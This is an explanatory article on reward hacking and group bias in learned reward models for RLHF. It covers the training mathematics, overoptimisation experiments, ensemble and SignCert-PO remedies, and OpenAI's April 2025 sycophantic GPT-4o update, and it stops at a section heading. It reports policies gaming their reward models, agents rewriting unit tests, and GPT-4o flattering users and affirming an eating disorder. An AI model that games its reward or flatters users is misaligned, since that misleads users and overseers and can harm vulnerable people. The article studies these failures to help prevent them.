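# Reward hacking and group bias in learned reward models

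## How reward models work and the two ways they fail

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. To train it, developers have people or an AI system pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict the choice. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which generates the text or images. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

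Developers want helpful answers or good pictures (the intended reward), but they train the policy on the reward model's score (the proxy reward). The proxy can diverge from the intended reward in at least two ways. In reward hacking, the policy finds responses that score well without being good. In group bias, the reward model scores, predicts or represents some groups of people systematically worse than others, though nothing in the task justifies the difference. These failures can occur together or separately.

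Learned reward models are now one of several sources of feedback in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest edition 29 November 2026), describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training". Another piece is training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply broadly but need comparison data and can be opaque, while coded checks are reliable but work only where a program can verify the outcome. Between these two methods are AI judges, language models that read a response, often with a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), and grade it. They extend training to open-ended tasks, but the results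 depend strongly on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

Companies only partly document their training practice. Based on their technical reports, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. It also notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, for tasks that are hard to verify. So learned judgement remains in use where no program can check the answer. An agent that rewrites the unit tests it has to pass is hacking a coded grader, which is a separate problem from errors in a learned score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes this exploit as an attack on the environment.

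### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard pipeline into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask labellers to choose between them, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally, they optimise the policy against the reward model.

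Comparisons are attractive because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious. The preference label alone does not show which of these traits led to the choice.

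To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

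loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the gradient that corrects the scores is about seven times larger. Most of the learning therefore comes from comparisons that the network gets wrong.

The network is usually a language model with a small addition, which Lambert describes as a linear layer that converts the model's last internal state into a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that, for fixed internal features, fitting this layer is logistic regression on the differences in those features between the chosen and rejected responses. Errors can get in because the layer gives weight to any feature that tends to differ between the two, whether or not it made the chosen responses better. If the preferred answers in the data happen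 to be longer, the layer gives weight to length, which becomes a spurious feature.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where f depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This makes it harder to measure bias by placing the same response under two different prompts, because the training data only compare responses to the same prompt.

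### From scores to a policy

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift towards responses unlike any the reward model saw in training, where the scores are least reliable. The usual objective therefore charges for the drift:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model scores accurately and helps prevent it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

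The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A per-prompt constant multiplies every response by the same factor and disappears into Z(x), so it has no effect on the policy.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 2. With β = 1, the solution favours the better-scoring one by about 7 to 1, the same 88% as before. With β = 0.5 the odds are 55 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are nearly 500 million to 1. A weaker penalty also amplifies errors in the scores. A bonus of 0.5 for a spurious feature multiplies the odds by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 150 at β = 0.1, so a small error can dominate the output if the penalty is weak enough.

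Developers can't compute this solution directly, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. They approach it by several routes.

The classic reinforcement learning algorithm for training a policy with a reward model is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes small updates that raise the probability of responses that scored higher than expected. A separate network, about as large as the policy, predicts the expected score.

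Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and the algorithm standardises their rewards within the group:

advantage of response i = (reward i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 into advantages of roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Subtracting the mean removes the per-prompt constant, which suits a reward model that learned only from comparisons within a prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the differences, so rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 produce the same advantages. When the responses to a prompt are nearly equal in quality, a slight preference for a spurious feature can therefore produce as strong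 a training signal as a large difference in quality would.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a policy, without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It still optimises against the reward model, since a larger n makes it more likely to draw a response that the reward model overrates, but the pressure is milder than with PPO. According to Lambert, PPO moves much further from the reference model, measured in KL, than best-of-n does.

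Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. The reward is now implicit in the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. Because the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption are the same, a labeller's bias towards confident prose or an unrepresentative pool of labellers can distort the implicit reward just as it would an explicit one. Lambert notes that such methods are still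 prone to overoptimisation, the stage at which increasing the proxy reward reduces the intended reward.

### Testing a reward model

The usual test of a reward model is whether it ranks a known good response above a known bad one. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, runs this test on chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each paired with one chosen and one rejected response. It also tests DPO-trained models, using their implicit rewards.

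*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. The best, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter AI judge at 82.1%. One part of the benchmark covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model loses marks there if its scores for "red" and "green" differ by more than its scores for right and wrong answers.

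Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on downstream tasks under best-of-16 sampling. The link was much weaker for PPO. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, any benchmark score between about 50 and 68 led to similarly good results. Some of the top scorers hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the policy did. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient.

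One likely contributor is that the responses change during PPO. A benchmark tests the reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Best-of-16 samples from an unchanged model, so the reward model still scores ordinary responses. PPO updates the policy, so the reward model must score the responses the updated policy produces, called the policy-induced distribution. An error that is rare in the audit distribution may be common in the policy-induced one because PPO rewards the policy for responses that trigger it.

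### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the proxy reward while the intended reward stalls or falls. According to Wang and colleagues, higher scores typically go with better responses early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy to produce kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, and the scores for these depend mainly on superficial correlates of quality.

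Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may also score well on new prompts, because the fault is in the reward model that scores it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point, but the proxy counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.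 Hackability is a property of the two reward functions, so a pair can be hackable even if no training run finds the bad switch. Once randomised policies are allowed, almost every useful proxy is hackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a base policy. The two definitions disagree about a common case. Suppose a policy's true quality rises from 50 to 70 during training, then falls to 60 while the proxy keeps rising. The policy is past the point of overoptimisation, and the stall-or-fall definition counts the fall as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* does not if the base policy is the starting one, because 60 is still an improvement on 50. The fall matters when deciding when to stop training, but the comparison with the base policy may be the better guide to whether to deploy the result at all.

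None of this requires any difference between groups of people, and every user gets the same bad answer. Lambert's examples are policies that learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model's training rewards them.

### Group bias

Group bias is a systematic difference in how a reward model scores, predicts or represents different groups that the task does not justify. Researchers measure at least three kinds of group bias, and a reward model can show one without showing another.

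A reward model can give unequal scores to equivalent content. The cleanest test for this on text uses a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which the reward model scored an identical response under both prompts. It gave systematically higher scores under the white versions and the male versions.

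Part of that gap may be harmless, because GRPO subtracts any per-prompt constant, which has no effect on the optimal policy. More troubling, the size of the gap depended on which prompt the response was sampled under, which a constant can't explain. Responses sampled under white prompts gained 0.331 when scored under the white prompt, while those sampled under black prompts gained only 0.153. The reward model scored content higher when it was tailored to the demographic detail in the prompt. GRPO doesn't remove this effect, so it rewards the policy for tailoring its responses in the same way.

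Image reward models allow a more direct test, since the prompt can stay fixed while the picture changes, so the constant cancels. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched images that varied in the apparent race or gender of the person shown but kept the rest of the scene constant. Two reward models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of White people highest. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, generally ranked photos of Black people last. With VQAScore, another measure of fit, images of White people scored above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. In this part of the study, the researchers scored the images without any optimisation, so the bias was present before any policy could exploit it.

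Differences in average reward between groups are harder to interpret than differences within matched pairs, because texts from different groups may deserve different rewards, a possibility that matched pairs rule out. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences in mean reward between groups in every reward model it covered. The differences were smaller in the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, which is some evidence that better reward models are also fairer.

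A reward model can predict the choices of some groups less accurately than those of others, and its overall accuracy can hide a large gap. Suppose it predicts 75% of choices correctly for a group that supplies nine tenths of the test data, and 60% for a group that supplies the rest. Its overall accuracy is 73.5%, which doesn't reveal the lower accuracy for the smaller group. The reward model may just be closer to guessing what the smaller group prefers, without necessarily giving that group's preferred answers low scores. The policy then receives a noisier signal about what those people want.

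Measuring this requires knowing who made each choice and deciding which groups to count. That decision affects which faults can be found. One list of demographic groups in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models reward, has ten entries under race and two under age, "old" and "nonOld". A fault that affected only teenagers would not show up in results grouped this way.

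**Reward models can give some groups' preferences more weight than others.** The Bradley–Terry formula has a single reward function, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, assumes that all labellers share the same underlying preferences. Real labellers differ in expertise, values and consistency. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, adds labellers' psychology and culture, and the interface they use, to the factors that a single number has to capture. When labellers disagree along group lines, the fitted reward favours the group that supplied more of the comparisons.

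An accuracy test can miss this fault if its comparisons come from the same pool of labellers, because a reward model that reproduces the majority's preferences will score well. More data from the same pool doesn't help. Liu and colleagues argue that the developer must first decide what the reward should estimate: an average over everyone, a separate value for each subgroup, a personal value for each user, or a compromise that works across all of them.

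## Optimising against a proxy when the true reward is known

To observe overoptimisation, a researcher has to measure the intended reward as well as the proxy. This is expensive with human labellers, because tracking the intended reward takes many judgements at many points of the optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a large reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, trained policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to score the results. The models date from the GPT-3 period, but researchers still use the design to test remedies.

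### The gold-reward experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on instruction-following. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Policies generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the response the gold model scored higher was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

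They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-n the distance follows from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A thousand samples give a KL of about 5.9, and 60,000 give about 10. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, they are

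best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both, α is the benefit of optimising and β is the rate at which further optimisation erodes it. Their values depend on the proxy.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n gain peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5. It falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, beyond which the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since d = 5 means a KL of 25, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach that.

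The coefficients are not comparable between the two formulas, because a logarithm grows slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until d was about 8,100. Raising β to 0.5 moves the peak to d = 2.7, where the gain is 1.4, and the gain falls to zero at d = 7.4. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

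Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula does more than fit the data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward for these methods, and the formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

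The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice among ten samples was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred samples, the top choice was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and its scores are open to dispute.

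KL distance was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Improving the policy and overoptimising it both took much more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Knowing a safe KL distance for one method is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

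### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward, and noise accounts for the other point. Selecting for a higher proxy score would therefore still raise the gold reward, by half as much.

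The gold score can fall only if the relation between proxy and gold changes during optimisation. Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens when optimisation takes the policy beyond the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that rewards length may keep rewarding it even when more text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to failures of this kind, and part of the shortfall in α to noise.

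Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size while β shrank as proxies grew, which suggests that larger proxies mainly extrapolate better. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

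More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. But Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. Their theory explains this by treating the rewards of responses as draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws lies about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above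 the mean, so no method can gain more than that from the data, however hard it optimises.

These returns diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the predicted gain grows by only about 41%. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted very well (R² of 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and the data could not distinguish between them. The data did rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise.

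### Whether a proxy can be unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A constant proxy is unhackable because nothing raises it, and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable. They proved that these are the only unhackable proxies if policies may randomise freely.

In the simplest case, suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither it nor the true reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Choosing between these two with a weighted coin gives mixtures whose value varies continuously from worst to best. Suppose some other policy has the same value as a 40% mixture (one that uses the best policy 40% of the time) under the proxy, but the same value as a 60% mixture under the true reward. Switching from this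 policy to the 50% mixture raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, so mixtures like these always exist. The theorem applies to any set of policies that fills a region of the space, however small, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that already score near the top or only nearly deterministic ones. The policies within a fixed KL distance of a reference model normally fill such a region, so a KL limit doesn't guarantee against hacking either. But for a finite list of sufficiently different policies, such as saved checkpoints, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

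The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not predict whether hacking will happen or how bad it will be. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if a single change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, however small the loss. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Their example is a robot that would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and that possibility is no reason to distrust the dishwashing reward. The proxies in the gold-reward experiment were hackable by this definition, but optimising against them still improved the policy for a good while, so the practical problem is keeping that improvement.

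### Stopping early and penalising drift

The obvious remedy is to stop optimising near the peak of the gold score. This is easy in the experiment, where the gold score is visible. In practice, a developer sees only the proxy score and cannot tell from it when the peak has passed, so they need either regular human evaluation or a KL limit fixed in advance. Aouad and colleagues propose that this limit should grow in proportion to log M. If the developer sets it lower, they miss improvement that the data could support, and if they set it higher, the risk of overoptimisation grows. The developer still has to determine the limit's starting level by measurement.

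A KL penalty limits drift throughout training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gap between optimising the gold reward and optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with the inverse of the penalty. This supports using a penalty, but doesn't show that a penalty is better than early stopping. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

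Gao and colleagues also considered collecting fresh labels during the run and training a new proxy to replace the old one. If their curve holds at every stage with the same coefficients, splitting a run of length d into k equal stages adds β · d · log k to the final gold reward. In the example with β = 0.5, four stages would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the formula can't hold for very large k.

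### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several proxies and optimise against all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold-reward setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random.

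They compared three ways to combine the scores. Suppose four members score a response at 1, and a fifth overrates it at 6.

- The mean is 2, so the faulty member still doubles the reward.
- The worst case, the lowest of the five scores, is 1.
- The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, and with a weight of 0.5 the score is 0.

With best-of-n, neither of the two cautious methods overoptimised with up to 12,500 samples, but using the ensemble mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing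 overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. An ensemble can therefore make a much smaller KL penalty sufficient, which leaves the policy freer to improve.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they were used for optimisation, by picking the best of 16 responses, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

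This diversity made ensembles more useful. When a larger reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts, those chosen by best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. The ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' study all shared their pretraining, so more varied ensembles might have done better.

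Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found five reward hacks that no ensemble prevented. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, against about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble scored the changed outputs higher.

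A little algebra shows why. Write each member's score as

score of member i = true reward + shared error + individual error of member i.

Averaging over many ensemble members cancels their individual errors if those errors are independent and centred on zero. An error that all members share remains in the average. It also adds nothing to the variance, so the uncertainty penalty doesn't correct for it, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove it because it raises that score too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in general that optimising against an ensemble with unbiased errors approaches the result of optimising the gold reward as the ensemble grows, but that hacking persists if the members share their errors.

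Partial overlap is enough to do most of the damage. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, worked out a simple case in which m equally good models vote on questions with two possible answers. The accuracy of the ensemble is

Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + c(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s² measures how noisy each model is, and c is the correlation between their errors. With s² = 4, one model is right 69% of the time. Five models with uncorrelated errors are right 87% of the time, and twenty are right 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reach 74%, and no number of models gets past 76%.

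A developer who wants a better ensemble should therefore look for members that fail in different ways, since adding more similar ones will probably help little. Coste and colleagues found only small gains beyond four or five members.

### Errors from sparse data and errors in the labels

Some errors arise because the data contain too few comparisons of certain responses. If one answer is better than another by 1 point under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller still prefers the worse one 27% of the time. These mistakes average out over a thousand comparisons, but a dataset with only one comparison of the two answers has a 27% chance of ranking them wrongly.

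Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, showed that chance results in sparse preference data can mislead a policy. A poor answer that appears only once in the data may win its comparison by luck, and the policy then learns to produce it. A policy that already gives a good answer can also unlearn it if that answer loses its only comparison by luck. They constructed problems with three possible answers in which DPO and several related methods fail in these ways at least about 10% of the time. In one, most of the data covers the best answer, yet the policy ends up with a reward more than 0.15 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the policy starts out as the best available and loses more than 0.1.

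Staying close to the initial model does not prevent either failure. The KL penalty measures distance from that model, which need not have produced the preference data, so a response can be common under the initial model but rare in the comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian propose giving more weight to well-covered responses and gradually adjusting the labels so that untrustworthy comparisons stop influencing the policy. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers.

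More data directly fixes such accidents, but not errors built into the labels. If labellers systematically prefer confident answers to correct ones, a proxy trained on a larger sample learns this preference more exactly, and can rank worse answers above better ones. The random flips in Coste and colleagues' experiment were much more benign. When a quarter of the labels flip at random, an answer that always won now wins 75% of the time, so a proxy with enough data can still learn that it is better.

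An ensemble of reward models helps to the extent that its members score answers differently where training data are sparse, since their disagreement marks those regions. Members trained on the same comparisons share any chance errors in the labels. Their disagreement will not reveal a bias in the labels that every member has learned, or a region without data where they all happen to extrapolate in the same direction. The preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' study seems to be an example of the second problem. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them.

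### Discounting fragile updates

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, so recent methods try to detect unreliable scores using only one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the sign of the advantage, which in methods like GRPO determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. If an error in the reward model puts a bad response above its group's mean, training reinforces that response.

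Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip the sign:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group average.

The features are the reward model's internal representation of the response. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a threshold. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, giving radii of 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3, while the second becomes −0.5. The method reverses the second update because a small change to the reward model could have reversed it. The method adds negligible computation.

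Ono and colleagues tested this in the gold-reward setup, on summaries and general instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above a reference response. Plain training uses Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble column uses the uncertainty-weighted score.

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
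|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, plain training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, a rival method that regularises the reward model's training did better, at 78.3%. The benefit of SignCert-PO was largest when preference data were scarce, which fits the idea that it catches errors caused by sparse data.

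Ono and colleagues' ensembles had three members instead of the five used by Coste and colleagues, and the members were smaller to make the comparison fair on total size. These differences may explain why the ensembles performed poorly, which seems to contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, who had already seen a noticeable drop at three members. On the smallest policy, though, Ono and colleagues found that larger members did not help.

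SignCert-PO also did better than perfectly timed early stopping would have. On summarisation with the smallest policy, the gold reward under plain training peaked at a KL of about 100 and then collapsed, while SignCert-PO finished with a gold reward above that peak. But SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a very weak one (0.001), the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do. The radius also measures only how fragile a judgement is, so if a reward model firmly favours length, a long, bad answer will get a large radius and the method will allow the update. An ensemble misses the same kind of error when its members agree on it.

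### What a single gold reward leaves out

In the gold-reward design, the gold model supplies the labels, so they are correct by definition, apart from any noise the experimenters add. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and a policy can learn to exploit this too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment without human labellers can't measure how much this exploitation adds to overoptimisation.

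The amount of reward hacking measured also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies once with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and once with a general language model that had not seen the data. They found more reward hacking with the second judge. A gold model that shares the proxy's errors will make optimisation look safer than it is.

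The design also has only one gold reward, so it can't represent disagreement between groups of people. Suppose a change to the policy makes answers 1 point better for 90 users out of 100 and 3 points worse for the other 10. The average rises by 0.6, so a gold reward that tracks the average counts the change as progress. If the gold model undervalues the way some people write, a proxy that copies this bias exactly will count as perfectly accurate, and the gap between the two curves won't reveal the bias. To detect either problem, an experimenter would need a separate measure of the true reward for each group.

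## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, gave a public example of what happens when people reward the wrong answers. The gold-reward experiments can't show this. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were wrong or planning something harmful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

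OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) is short and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training and testing in more detail. Neither includes measurements from the training run, so outsiders can check the dates and decisions better than the explanation.

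### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

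In the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Other responses were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

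### What OpenAI changed in training
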